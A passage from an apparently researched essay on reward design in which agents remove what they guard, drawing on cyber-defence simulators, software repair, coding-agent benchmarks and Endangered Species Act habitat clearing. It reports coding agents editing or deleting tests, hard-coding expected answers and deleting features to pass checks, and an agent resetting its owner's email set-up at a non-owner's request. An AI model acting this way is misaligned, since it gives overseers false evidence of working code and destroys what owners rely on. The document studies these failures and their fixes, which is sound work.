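The results show how much the defender could gain by ending an episode early, which the penalty has to outweigh. An attacker trained on its own scored 320.2 against an undefended network in a full episode of 2,000 steps. It scored only 72.6 against a defender that chose its actions at random, because the defender broke the availability limit after about 140 steps, which ended the episode. Ignoring discounting, the early end saved the defender about 248 points. The 5,000-point penalty is about twenty times as large, so a deliberate lockdown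 would have been a very bad policy.

The defenders nevertheless took at least 300,000 training steps to learn to stay above the floor consistently. Kunz and colleagues describe the earlier lockdowns as accidental. The defenders learned to stop causing lockdowns, whereas a defender that had learned to exploit them would have caused them more often as training went on.

The accidents did the most harm to the attacker's training. In one experiment the attacker and defender learned together, and every lockdown reset both of them, so the attacker never got past a certain point in the network. By the time the defender had learned to respect the floor, the attacker was too far behind to catch up. It scored only 6 against an undefended network, far less than the 61.2 that a random attacker had scored in episodes of only 140 steps. Its score of 6 against the trained defender is therefore not evidence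 of a good defence.

Kunz and colleagues then kept the penalty but let the episode continue after a lockdown. The attacker trained this way scored 96.4 against the defender and 309.7 against an undefended network, the latter close to the score of the attacker trained alone. A later table in their paper gives 117.9 for what appears to be the same attacker on an undefended network, and they do not explain the difference. Both figures are far above 6. A researcher who looked only at the first contest would have wrongly attributed the defender's result to skill rather than to an untrained opponent.

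An availability floor also allows any outage that doesn't breach it. If availability counts every machine equally, a defender of CyberBattleSim's ten-machine network can keep four machines offline for the whole episode without penalty, even if they are the four that the attacker most wants and the users most need. Giving more weight to important machines would help, as would adding a small penalty for each offline machine while keeping the floor.

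Accidental lockdowns are one reason to train defenders in a simulator. In *Ask the Expert*, Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) write that unconstrained learning agents seriously degrade service for normal users during early exploration, but they do not measure this. They try to shorten that stage on CAGE 1 and CAGE 2 by having a language model recommend responses during training. The defender receives a bonus of at most 0.01 for following a recommendation. The recommendations often include restoring a machine, but the bonus is too small to cancel the penalty of 1 for doing so. On CAGE 2, the method raised the final score from −21.5 to −17.9 against one attacker and from −30.4 to −28.6 against another.

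### Sparse rewards and the missing isolation action

Bates and colleagues compared several rewards in Yawning Titan, a network simulator. They arranged the machines in a line, and the attacker spread from one to the next. Some rewards were sparse, given only when the whole network was in a particular state, while others were dense, changing with every machine gained or lost. To compare the rewards fairly, the researchers scored every defender by the largest number of machines compromised at any point within a step, including those the defender restored before the step ended. The table gives averages over networks of 2 to 50 machines and three orders of play, with 25 training runs for each combination.

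| Reward on each step | Mean number of compromised machines |
|---|---|
| +1 if no machine is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 |
| +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.69 |
| −1 per compromised machine, with charges for actions | 6.21 |
| −1 per compromised machine | 6.29 |
| −1 if all machines are compromised | 10.29 |

In Bates and colleagues' tests on a network of ten machines, the sparsity of the reward mattered much more than its sign. They subtracted 1 from the sparse positive reward, so that the defender received 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise. With a random order of play, the mean number of compromised machines rose only from 0.99 to 1.22. When they made the dense reward positive, with a point for each uncompromised machine, the mean rose from 6.33 to 6.80.

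This agrees with the theory for episodes of a fixed length, though a constant can still affect learning. When Bates and colleagues tried a wider range of constants, the standard algorithm learned poorly with some of them, because large errors in its value estimates crowded out improvements to the policy. Most of the difference disappeared once they separated the value updates from the policy updates.

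None of this work tests removing machines from the network. Yawning Titan has an action for isolating a machine, but the researchers did not use it, according to the 2025 version of the study. In the 2026 version, the defender could only scan the network, restore a machine and, in some experiments, place a decoy.

The best rewards in the table would be risky if the defender could isolate machines. They give a point for each step in which no machine is compromised, so a defender that isolated every machine before the attacker reached it would earn as much as one that kept the network clean and working. Bates and colleagues recommend sparse rewards aligned with the goal as the default for network defence. If the defender can isolate machines, the goal has to include keeping them online. The reward could, for example, give the point only when every machine is both clean and reachable.

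Yawning Titan's default reward penalises isolation. According to Bates and colleagues, the defender loses 10 points when it isolates a machine and nothing when it reconnects one. The reward has many other terms, including a loss of 1 point per step for each compromised machine once the attacker holds more than 30 per cent of the network. If an attacker would otherwise hold 20 machines out of 50 for 50 steps, the defender would lose 1,000 points under that term, and isolating one machine early in the attacker's path could prevent this for a 10-point penalty. The owner might well approve of a brief disconnection, but the penalty is the same whether the machine is offline for one step or for the rest of the episode. Bates and colleagues call the default values arbitrary and found no clear justification for their sizes.

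Restoration raises a similar question on a smaller scale, because restoring a real machine interrupts its work. Bates and colleagues emphasise that their sparse rewards led defenders to use disruptive actions sparingly, even without a penalty for them. This held on CAGE 2, where restorations fell from 86 to 66 per episode. On Yawning Titan it depended on the order of play. When the attacker moved first on each step, defenders with the sparse positive reward restored a machine on all 100 steps, compared with 81 for defenders that lost points for restoring. In the other two orders, the sparse-reward defenders restored less often than the penalised ones, mainly because they placed decoys instead.

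### Rewarding machines that are up and work that gets done

The alternative to charging for downtime is to reward the service itself. Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2019), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense*, use a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for ten servers. The defender can reinstall any server, which erases the attacker's progress but takes the server offline for seven steps. Its reward on each step is

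w × f(n/M) + (1 − w) × f((n + m)/M),

where *n* is the number of servers that are online and under its control, *m* is the number offline, *M* is the total and *f* is a function that rises from 0.27 when the share is zero to 0.98 when it is one.

The weight *w* sets how much reward the defender gets for an offline server. When *w* is 1, a setting called availability, the defender gets no reward while the server is down, so reinstalling needs no separate penalty. When *w* is 0, a setting called confidentiality, an offline server counts as fully safe. That may suit an owner who cares only about keeping secrets, but it gives the defender no reason to keep anything running.

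The published payoffs suggest that many servers were offline. In one version of the confidentiality game, the attacker scores for every server that is either compromised or offline, and its payoff of 65.2 is possible only if at least 33 per cent of the servers were in one of these states on average. The defender loses reward only for compromised servers, and its payoff of 97.7 means that at most about 6 per cent were compromised on average. At least a quarter must therefore have been offline. When attacks carried a smaller penalty, the same calculation gives more than two fifths. The defender caused this downtime, since only its reinstallations take servers offline in this game.

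This inference from the payoffs is the closest these experiments come to the failure in the worked example. It is limited because the defender's final strategy may combine learned policies with hand-written ones. It is also unclear how much of the downtime the reward caused, since both players' payoffs in the availability setting treat offline and compromised servers alike and so can't be used to compare downtime. None of the papers discussed here reports a trained defender that learned to shut services down to escape a penalty. But most of their defenders either couldn't shut services down or lost enough reward by doing so to make it unattractive, so the lack of such reports is weak evidence that a defender with the means and the motive would behave well.

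Even in the availability setting, a defender loses little reward by keeping a couple of servers permanently out of use, because *f* flattens out near the top. Taking two of the ten servers offline lowers the reward by only about 3 per cent, whereas a reward in direct proportion to the number of working servers would fall by 20 per cent. Eghtesad and colleagues explain that a short-sighted defender, with a discount factor of 0.9, may instead do best by never reinstalling anything, because the loss of reward comes at once and the benefit much later. They used 0.99, although it makes learning harder.

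*CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) rewards the defender for completed jobs instead of for keeping machines running. Each machine in the simulator generates jobs, and the defender earns the value of every job completed, so downtime lowers the reward without a separate penalty. The defender also loses points for its own actions and for every machine the attacker holds. If a machine can't run a job, a connected machine with spare capacity can take it over, so the defender can give up a redundant machine with little loss of reward. This is reasonable if the owner cares about the work and not about the particular machine.

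The general model lets the defender remove machines from the network, but the experiments' list of actions does not include this. The defender could clean, restore, upgrade and scan machines, save their state, and block connections between them. One result shows how a reward for work penalises defence that disrupts it. Against the trained attacker, a fixed routine of scanning every seven days and fully resetting every 30 days scored −442.2, while doing nothing scored −38.4 and the trained defender scored −14.7. The routine probably did so badly because a full reset discards unfinished work and keeps machines busy while they recover.

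Lanier and Vorobeychik also varied the value of a job from 0.1 to 10, with the loss for a compromised machine fixed at 1 per step. As jobs became more valuable, the defender scanned less often and tended to abandon defence, because defensive actions hold up work. Raising the penalty for those actions had the same effect, and in extreme cases the defender stopped defending altogether. If a job really is worth ten times as much as a step of compromise, this may be what the owner wants. But a designer who raised the value of work only to discourage shutdowns would get a defender that keeps every machine running and leaves many of them compromised.

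## Software repair and language-model agents that delete what they guard

Programs that repair software can remove things far more freely than most of the network defenders could. They can delete a line of code, a whole feature or the test that reports a fault, and researchers have counted how often some of them do. But many of these deletions resemble the worked example only on the surface. Four questions help to tell them apart:

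- Did a penalty or test depend on an object's condition, so that a missing object counted as one in good condition?
- Did that score shape the behaviour, through training or another kind of search, or did it only grade the result?
- Was the removed thing the asset itself or the instrument that measured it?
- Did a person ask for the removal?

A case closely matches the worked example if the answers are, in order, yes, yes, the asset, and no. The third answer also determines which repair would help, because accurate measurement eliminates the gain from tampering with the measurement but not the gain from removing the asset.

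### Repairs that evolve

GenProg repairs software by evolution. It produces many variants of a faulty program, runs them on human-written tests, and gives more offspring to the variants that pass more tests. In an evaluation by MIT Lincoln Labs, GenProg "fixed" a sorting routine by making it return an empty list, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*.

The empty list closely matches the worked example. The score that drove the search depended only on order, nobody wanted an empty list, and the routine's purpose was to return the numbers that went missing. A test that the output contains every number from the input would have worked as an absence charge. The main difference is that GenProg evolves a program rather than learning a policy, so it had no stream of future penalties to avoid.

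In another project, the score limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever. This is avoidance because the programs still existed but did nothing.

A third anecdote in the collection comes from separate experiments, which scored programs by how close their output was to a target stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly scored perfectly although they were plainly broken. One of them had deleted the target files when it ran, and the scoring function gave full marks when those files were missing.

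The scores depended on the target files, so restoring them would have exposed the broken programs. The program that deleted the files also gained no advantage, because all its rivals received perfect scores too. Evolution favours a variant only when it scores better than others, so the deletion probably arose by accident, with no selection pressure to refine it.

### Patches that only delete

*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) checked the published patches of GenProg and two similar systems, RSRepair and AE. All three propose changes to a faulty program and are supposed to accept a patch only if the patched program gives the correct output on every test. The bugs came from a shared set of 105 in widely used software, such as the programming language PHP and the image library libtiff.

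| System | Patches checked | Passed all tests when rerun | Of those, equivalent to a single deletion | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 104 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 37 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 22 | 3 |

The fourth column counts patches that amount to deleting one statement or block of code, or to inserting one command that stops a function or program early. Some of these patches looked more complicated but had the same effect.

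Most of the patches that failed the rerun had passed earlier because the scripts used to evaluate them were faulty. For libtiff, 73 of 78 test scripts checked only whether the program exited without an error, and did not check the image it produced. For PHP, the script that judged each patch was written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a patch that damaged PHP badly enough to crash the script could count as a success.

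The deletions that passed had a different cause. Often only one test used the feature, and that test exercised the faulty part. Suppose a program has 100 tests and fails only that one. Deleting the faulty code can make all 100 pass, and so can a correct repair. Both then get the same score, but the deletion is easier to find.

If another test needs the feature to work, a patch that deletes the feature fails that test, and the system rejects the patch. In the worked example, the absence charge had to exceed a threshold to protect the asset. Here one test is enough, because the system accepts only patches that pass every test. But every feature needs such a test, and people write test suites for human programmers, who would not normally delete a feature to get rid of a complaint about it.

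Some of the deleted code was protective. One bug in libtiff was a faulty check against integer overflow, which occurs when a number grows too large for the memory set aside for it. The tests included a case where the check raised a false alarm but none where it was needed. The patches removed the check and reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code on the victim's machine. Other patches left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files.

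Qi and colleagues then corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After they added tests for those, it produced none. Better tests stopped the deletions but did not produce repairs. Similarly, adding a constraint on presence in the worked example left no policy that met the damage budget.

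One reason is that GenProg could reach hardly any correct patches. A later system could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but only three of those patches were among the changes GenProg could make. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, which can only remove functionality. Kali and AE each found patches that passed the tests for 27 bugs, and GenProg did so for 18. The patches were correct for three bugs each with Kali and AE, and for two with GenProg. The older systems' deletions are therefore poor evidence that the search favored deletion over repair, because in most cases no correct repair was available to it. Kali's three correct patches also show that removing code is sometimes the right fix.

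### Security patches that remove the feature

Language models now write patches for security holes, and researchers often judge the patches with a test much like a condition penalty. They rerun an input that used to crash the program and count the hole as closed if the program no longer crashes. A patch can pass this test by deleting the feature that crashed.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this test misses. The researchers gave 11 agents 213 tasks from 32 real C and C++ projects. For each task, the agents received the code, a crashing input, a crash report and the tools to build and run the program. To judge the patches, the researchers generated more inputs that triggered the same vulnerability, as well as harmless inputs. A patch had to stop every crash, give the same output as a correctly repaired program on the harmless inputs, and pass the project's own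 tests.

On average, the agents stopped the original crash in 83.1 per cent of tasks but solved only 45.3 per cent. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped 97.2 per cent of the crashes and solved 59.2 per cent of the tasks. Comparing outputs on harmless inputs serves the same purpose as the penalty for lost service in the database example. When the researchers left out that comparison, the share of tasks counted as solved rose by 8.1 percentage points on average.

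Some agents stopped a crash by deleting the operation that caused it or the entire feature around it. In one task, an agent called Buttercup had to fix an overflow in nDPI, a library that identifies network traffic. Buttercup deleted the whole block of code that extracts information about encrypted connections, which stopped the crash but removed an important function from the library.

Shen and colleagues don't report how often such deletions occurred. The most common failure they found was adding a check that was too narrow. Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original crash but failed the fuller checks, 41 added such a check near the crash, so other inputs could still trigger the vulnerability. Deletion can also be the correct fix, for instance when a program crashes because it releases the same memory twice.

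Other measurements support the claim that patches can pass checks without correctly repairing the software, but not that agents generally tend to delete code. *SoK* (2026), a review of a United States government competition for automated security repair, reports that human reviewers found errors in patches that had passed every automatic check. They found errors in 20 of 53 such patches from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and in 26 of 57 from a system called MultiRetrieval. In one of these patches, the error was wrong colours at the edges of an image rather than a deletion.

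*Why LLMs Fail* (2026) found the opposite weakness, in that the patches it examined mostly kept the feature working but left the vulnerability open. On scales from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.832 for preserving the program's functions and 0.251 for security. Agents that can run the crashing input and revise their patch, as in *PatchBench*, have a better chance of finding a change that stops the crash, whether or not it repairs the fault.

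A patch can also remove part of what a feature does. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, describe a bug in PHP's range function, which builds a list of evenly spaced values between two endpoints. The function crashed on some mixtures of input types. One possible patch rejects any mixture of a number and text. This stops the crash and passes PHP's earlier tests, but the function is supposed to accept a mixture such as 9.9 and the text "0". The stricter patch fails a test for that case, which the developers added with their own fix.

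Le and colleagues therefore recommend tests that developers wrote for the fix itself. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly counts a patch as successful in its 116 repair tasks only if the patch blocks all the attacks and passes tests of the affected functions.

None of these experiments trained an agent on the crash test, so they don't show that the test taught agents to delete features. Le and colleagues explain that it could, because developers increasingly train models on runs that passed a benchmark, and every false pass then becomes an example of a superficial patch that was accepted. A crash test used this way would reward deletion as much as repair, and deletion usually takes less work.

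### Deleting the test that fails

Tests also provide much of the reward used to train coding agents. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent receives an old version of a real project and a description of a fault that the developers later fixed. When the agent finishes, a program runs tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, and the results determine the reward. One known way to earn this reward without fixing the fault is to modify or delete tests.

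If the score counts failures only among the tests that still exist, deleting a failing test improves it, just as deleting the worst server reduced the total damage. Unlike the servers, though, a test is usually a tool for checking an asset rather than an asset itself, and rerunning the original tests reveals the failure again. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) gives this kind of tampering its own category, which covers changing tests or expected outputs and adding instructions to skip a test. It separately lists interference with the program that runs the tests.

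Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) devised *ImpossibleBench* to measure such behaviour without judging each case. They changed the tests in two existing benchmarks to contradict the written task, either by altering one expected answer or by adding a second test that required a different answer from the first. They told the agents to follow the written task, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was wrong, so any agent that passed must have broken those instructions.

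In SWE-bench, whose tasks are real faults in large projects, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks with one altered answer and 54 per cent of those with contradictory tests. In LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, it passed only 2.9 per cent of the tasks with one altered answer. Models cheated in different ways. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, Anthropic's Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder changed the tests in more than 79 per cent of their passes. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including code that detected a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

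These figures count every change to a test, so the share of outright deletions is unknown. They also measure obedience better than damage, because the altered tests were wrong and an agent that edited one may have left correct code behind. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the newer Claude models in the study cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Three changes reduced the cheating. Hiding the tests brought it close to zero, but the agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only, and restoring any altered ones before scoring, kept legitimate performance intact and stopped agents from gaining by editing tests. Like the fixed list of servers, this ensures that a missing test still counts, but it did not stop agents from writing code that recognised the tests. The third change let an agent end the task by asking for human help. On the contradictory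 SWE-bench tasks, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

An agent may delete a test file without cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming problems, along with test files they could edit. Only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deleted the test script, in five or six runs (the paper's table and text differ). Its solution was correct every time, and in the paper's example it deleted the files after the tests had passed. The researchers think Gemini had learned in training to clean up its own test files. The deletions did not raise its score, so a monitor that treated every missing test file as reward hacking would have misclassified these runs.

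Nine of the problems had tests that rejected some valid answers. Codex wrote the expected answers into its program on four of those nine and on one of the other 145, while Claude Code did so on three of the nine and three of the 145. As in *ImpossibleBench*, agents cheated far more often when an honest solution could not reliably pass the tests.

### An email account reset to protect a secret

Agents with access to real accounts can delete things unrelated to a test. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers tried to make a small group of agents misbehave. Each agent had an owner, an email account and its own virtual machine. One of them, Ash, ran on Kimi K2.5, a language model whose weights are public.

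A researcher who was not Ash's owner asked it to keep a secret, a made-up password, and Ash agreed within limits. Ash then revealed that the secret existed, but not the password, and the researcher asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting messages. As she kept pressing, it looked for other methods and found that it could reset the whole email account on its own machine. She asked for the reset, but Ash kept looking for alternatives before offering it again as a "nuclear" solution. She approved it, then approved it again when Ash checked with her once more.

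Ash then deleted its local email set-up and could no longer use its mail. It reported that the secret was gone, but the owner found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The owner had to reinstall the email software by hand.

This case differs from the worked example in nearly every respect, although it also looks like an agent destroying something to end its exposure. Shapira and colleagues describe no penalty for exposure, in training or afterwards. A person with no authority over the owner's account asked for the deletion several times. Ash destroyed the owner's means of using the mailbox, but the secret survived. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a conflict between obedience and secrecy may explain what Ash did, but say that the case doesn't establish such a conflict. They also point out that Ash could have asked the researcher to change her password.

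If a designer had penalised Ash for every secret it could still find in its mail, the reset would have ended the penalty but left the message on the server, much as covering the damage sensor would stop the penalty without preventing damage.

### Which cases match

The table applies the four questions to each case. It leaves out deletions with other causes, such as when an agent deleted PocketOS's database while trying to get past an obstacle. It also leaves out the *Road Runner* agents, which died to collect more points rather than to escape a loss.

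| Case | Absence counted as good condition | Score shaped the behaviour | What the agent or program removed | Person asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg's empty list | yes | yes, by evolution | asset | no |
| Deleted target files | no, the score measured the output | only by accident | instrument | no |
| Repair systems' deletions | yes | yes, by search | asset | no |
| Feature deleted from nDPI | yes | unknown | asset | no |
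| Tests changed in *ImpossibleBench* | no, the tests measured the code | possibly, in earlier training | instrument | no, the instructions forbade it |
| Gemini's deleted test scripts | no | probably not | instrument | no |
| Ash's email reset | no known score | no evidence | owner's email set-up | yes, but not the owner |

The empty list and the repair systems' deletions are the closest matches, and both come from programs that searched for a single patch. The deleted nDPI feature would also be a close match if training on crash tests had taught the model to delete features. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a coding agent, one rewarded only for stopping crashes and the other also for keeping the feature working. If the first copy deleted more features as training went on and the second did not, the crash reward would be the likely cause. The tasks would have to include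 some that the agent could repair properly, because an agent that can't find a proper repair may delete the feature for lack of an alternative, as GenProg did.

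## Conservation laws and landowners who clear habitat first

Forest owners in the United States have faced much the same incentive as the agent in the worked example, and economists have measured how they responded. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 makes it illegal to "take" an endangered animal, which includes harming it. From 1975 until September 2026, federal regulations counted serious damage to habitat as harm if the damage killed or injured the animals. An owner could therefore lose the right to cut down pines where a protected bird lived.

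The restriction applied only where a listed species was living. The owner of an identical but unoccupied forest next door could legally cut every tree, and no bird would then settle there. In effect, land without the bird had an absence score of zero. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, call such clearing pre-emptive habitat destruction. They quote a 1996 handbook in which the National Association of Home Builders told developers that the surest way to avoid trouble was to keep land uninhabitable for protected species.

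### Woodpeckers and timber in North Carolina

The red-cockaded woodpecker lives in the pine forests of the American South. It usually nests in pines more than 70 years old, feeds in pines as young as 30, and may travel up to 15 miles to find a new home. Guidelines from 1985 required an owner to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony. Lueck and Michael cite estimates that setting aside 200 acres cost an owner between $30,000 and $200,000 in lost timber sales.

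In their model, an owner who cuts early loses *C*, because the trees have not reached their most profitable age. An owner who waits runs a risk *p* that birds will move in and officials will find them. The owner then loses *L*, which is the value of the timber minus whatever the land can still earn, for instance from quail hunting. Cutting early pays if

C < pL,

which is the break-even condition from the first section with a probability added. If *C* is 2 and *L* is 10, as in the original example, the owner cuts once *p* exceeds 20 per cent. Better enforcement increases *p* and so leads to more cutting, much as a heavier penalty for damage led the agent to destroy the asset.

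Lueck and Michael tested the model on 1,199 privately owned forest plots that the government surveyed in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. Owners cut 385 of the plots between the surveys. They counted the known woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot, and allowed for the type of owner, the productivity of the site, and the age, species and value of the trees. The table gives the estimated chance that an owner cut a 50-year-old stand during those years. The last two columns use the average number of colonies near plots in each area.

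| Distance within which colonies count | No colonies | Coastal plain | Sandhills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 miles | 44.7% | 44.9% | 46.9% |
| 10 miles | 44.1% | 44.4% | 49.7% |
| 15 miles | 44.1% | 44.3% | 50.9% |

The Sandhills are five counties with a dense woodpecker population. On the 15-mile measure, having that many colonies nearby raised the chance of cutting by 6.8 percentage points. Owners there also cut their trees 2.5 to 3.3 years younger than owners in areas with few colonies. Lueck and Michael think it more likely that a few owners made large changes than that everyone made small ones. If one owner in ten cut trees at 40 years old instead of 70, the average would fall by three years. Ben Cone, a landowner who became famous for fighting the restrictions, began cutting his trees at 40 years old instead of 80.

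They estimate that owners cut between 5,090 and 15,144 extra acres to avoid the law. Under ideal conditions, that land could have supported 25 to 76 colonies. The estimate for the Sandhills alone is 21 to 67 colonies, and private land there held only 84 in the early 1980s.

These estimates depend heavily on the Sandhills. Woodpeckers made almost no difference at the numbers typical of the rest of the coastal plain, so anything else that led Sandhills owners to cut more, such as nearby sawmills, could produce a similar pattern. Lueck and Michael used one set of timber prices for the whole region and had no data on the distance to mills. The statistical evidence is also modest. The 5-mile effect could be due to chance, and the estimates behind the 2.5 and 3.3 years pass the usual 5 per cent test only because the researchers tested for an effect in one direction. The estimates could also be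 too low, because some owners near colonies may already have been barred from cutting.

The study also does not give the law's overall effect on woodpecker habitat, because the restrictions kept some occupied forest standing and Lueck and Michael had no way to estimate how much.

### Other owners and other species

Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* reached a similar conclusion from different data. Owners who were close to woodpecker habitat, or thought they were, were more likely to cut their timber and, when they did, more likely to clear the whole stand. Adler's *Anti-Conservation Incentives* reports that Zhang put the increase at 25 per cent for owners who knew of or suspected a group of the birds within a mile.

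Adler, a law professor and a critic of the Act, also describes a 2006 study by List, Margolis and Osgood of land near Tucson, Arizona. The government had proposed some of it as critical habitat, land it considers important to a species' survival, for a small owl. Owners developed this land a year earlier on average than equivalent land outside the proposed area. The government published its proposal months before any restrictions followed, which gave owners time to act. Undeveloped land in the proposed area also lost value relative to other land, so fear of regulation explains the earlier development better than rising demand from the growing city does.

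In *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act* (2004), however, Lueck and Michael repeated their analysis with a survey of 530 North Carolina forest owners covering 1993 to 1997 and found little sign of early cutting. They suggest this may be because the survey recorded less about the trees, and because the government relaxed its enforcement after 1992. Another possible explanation is that the survey left out timber companies. In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act*, Michael (1998) found that companies responded to the incentive but other private owners did not.

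One result from the 1990s survey supports the model. Some owners collect fallen pine needles and sell them as garden mulch, which they can keep doing when woodpeckers live in the trees. These owners therefore lose less if a restriction comes. They did not cut early near colonies, and may even have waited longer than usual. But they made up only about 6 per cent of the owners, roughly 30 people, so the finding needs support from other evidence.

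### Safe harbor agreements

In 1995 the US Fish and Wildlife Service, which enforces the Act on land, began offering owners in the Sandhills a deal called a safe harbor agreement. The two sides record how many woodpeckers live on the land as a baseline, and the owner promises to look after the habitat of those birds. If more birds arrive, the owner takes on no new duties and may later cut the trees they use, so long as the baseline population keeps its habitat. An owner with no woodpeckers has a baseline of zero, so new birds would not stop the owner from cutting timber.

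The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2015) reported that 11 such agreements covered 2.5 million acres of private land, and that the number of woodpecker family groups had risen by 25 per cent since 1995. It credits both the agreements and related efforts, and the figures alone don't show how much each contributed.

*Perverse Incentives and Safe Harbors in the Endangered Species Act* (2019) provides better evidence by comparing timber harvests on individual land parcels. Joining the programme was associated with a drop of 7 to 13 percentage points in harvesting. That is at least as large as the 6.8-point increase in the earlier study, although the two figures come from different data. Owners choose whether to join, so those who did may have meant to keep their trees anyway. To reduce this problem, the study matches participants with similar owners and compares changes across the groups, but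 these methods can't account for every difference in the owners' plans.

Smith, Brust and colleagues (2018), in *How effective is the Safe Harbor program*, followed 55 woodpecker territories in the Sandhills from 1980 to 2014, 30 of them on land that joined the programme. Over the programme's first 19 years, the chance that birds had abandoned a territory rose from about 6 to 20 per cent on other land and stayed near zero on enrolled land. Enrolled territories had been doing slightly better from the start. More of them also received artificial nest holes (87 per cent, against 68 per cent of the others), which may explain the result. Woodpeckers on enrolled land began laying earlier in the year, but they did not raise more young.

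The agreements also cover only the owners who sign them. In 2006, eleven years after the programme began in the Sandhills, officials published a map of woodpecker groups in Boiling Spring Lakes, a town elsewhere in North Carolina, and announced that they would look for more habitat. Adler reports that the town issued 368 logging permits in the next eight months but few building permits. In *Perverse Incentives and the Endangered Species Act* (2008), Adler argued that voluntary programmes do very little to discourage clearing in advance. The 2019 harvest figures are evidence against that general claim, but they don't show that a voluntary programme deters owners who haven't signed.

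### Lowering the cost of keeping an asset

A safe harbor agreement reduces the burden of keeping the asset, whereas an absence charge penalizes its removal. The agreement suits a government that cannot punish removal because clearing unoccupied land is legal.

A designer could make a similar promise to an agent by limiting its loss from damage to an asset it is guarding to 0.2 per step. In the first section, an agent facing a removal penalty of 12 gave up its asset when a growing threat doubled the damage under guard to 0.4 per step, so that guarding would lose it 14 instead of 10. With the limit, guarding would still lose it 10 after the threat grew, and the agent would keep the asset.

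The limit must apply only while the agent is guarding. If it also covered an unguarded asset, the agent would lose 4 in total by neglecting it and would stop guarding. Safe harbor agreements contain the same condition, since owners get their assurance in return for looking after the habitat. One drawback of the limit is that an agent that could reduce the damage from 0.4 to 0.3 with a little extra effort would have no reason to, because it loses 0.2 either way.

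A promise about future increases doesn't help if keeping the asset already reduces the agent's reward too much, as in the original example. The designer would then have to offset most of the reward the agent currently loses by guarding, which amounts to a presence reward that the agent earns only while the asset is guarded. A landowner with many woodpeckers is in a similar position, because the landowner must still protect the baseline population under the agreement.

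### The law in 2026

On July 14, 2026, the Fish and Wildlife Service and its marine counterpart withdrew the regulation that defined harm. They explained why in a Federal Register final rule, *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026), which took effect on September 14. The agencies now read the Act as forbidding only acts aimed directly and intentionally at particular animals. They will not reopen permits issued under the old definition.

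According to the Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *Summary of the Final Rule Rescinding the Definition of ‘Harm’* (2026), private owners no longer have to consider incidental harm from work such as clearing brush or harvesting trees. Projects that need federal permits or money must still avoid threatening a species' survival or reducing the value of its critical habitat. But the government has designated critical habitat for only 995 of the 2,385 listed species.

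The change removes most of the reason to clear land before a bird arrives, because the owner can now clear it afterwards. It resembles setting the weight on damage to zero in the worked example, which removes the motive to guard the asset along with the motive to destroy it. Owners also have less reason to sign new safe harbor agreements, because they have less regulation to escape.

The rule may not last. The National Law Review's *Habitat Modification is No Longer Prohibited "Take" Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026) counted three lawsuits within days of the rule's publication. *DOJ defends rule rescinding ‘harm’ definition* (Fortozo, 2026) reported that the Justice Department was defending it in October. An owner who expects a court to restore the old definition has a reason to clear land while doing so is legal. Lueck and Michael describe a precedent in North Carolina, which proposed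 stricter rules on draining wetlands in 1999. Within a few months, landowners drained 15 to 20 times as much as in a normal year.

### How landowners differ from trained agents

Most of these owners removed habitat that might have attracted a protected bird, whereas the agent in the worked example destroys an asset that is already incurring a penalty. An owner who kills the birds would be a closer match. In 1987 a court convicted a Florida development company of killing two red-cockaded woodpeckers and cutting down and burying 200 of their nesting trees to make room for houses. People try to hide such crimes, so nobody knows how common they are, and the harvest studies do not measure them.

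Owners also care about things other than money. Adler describes a survey of landowners in the range of Preble's meadow jumping mouse, a rare rodent of Colorado and Wyoming. After the government listed the mouse, some owners improved its habitat and others made their land less suitable, and the two groups roughly cancelled out. Many refused to let biologists search for the mouse, which is closer to covering the sensor than to removing the asset. An agent trained only on penalties for the asset's poor condition and for effort has no attachment to the asset that could offset the gain from removing it.

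Unlike a designer, who can rewrite an agent's reward, a government cannot change what timber is worth to its owner. It can only add payments, penalties and promises, and a promise works only if the owner believes it. Owners can also respond to a rule they have only read about, while an agent that learns by trial and error usually has to remove the asset before it learns that doing so increases its reward.

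The size of the effect in North Carolina is therefore a poor guide to how often trained agents would remove an asset. It is an average over landowners with different costs, beliefs and attachments to their land, and most of them probably did not change their plans. Copies of a trained agent all follow the same policy, so if one has learned to remove the asset, the others will tend to remove it in the same circumstances.
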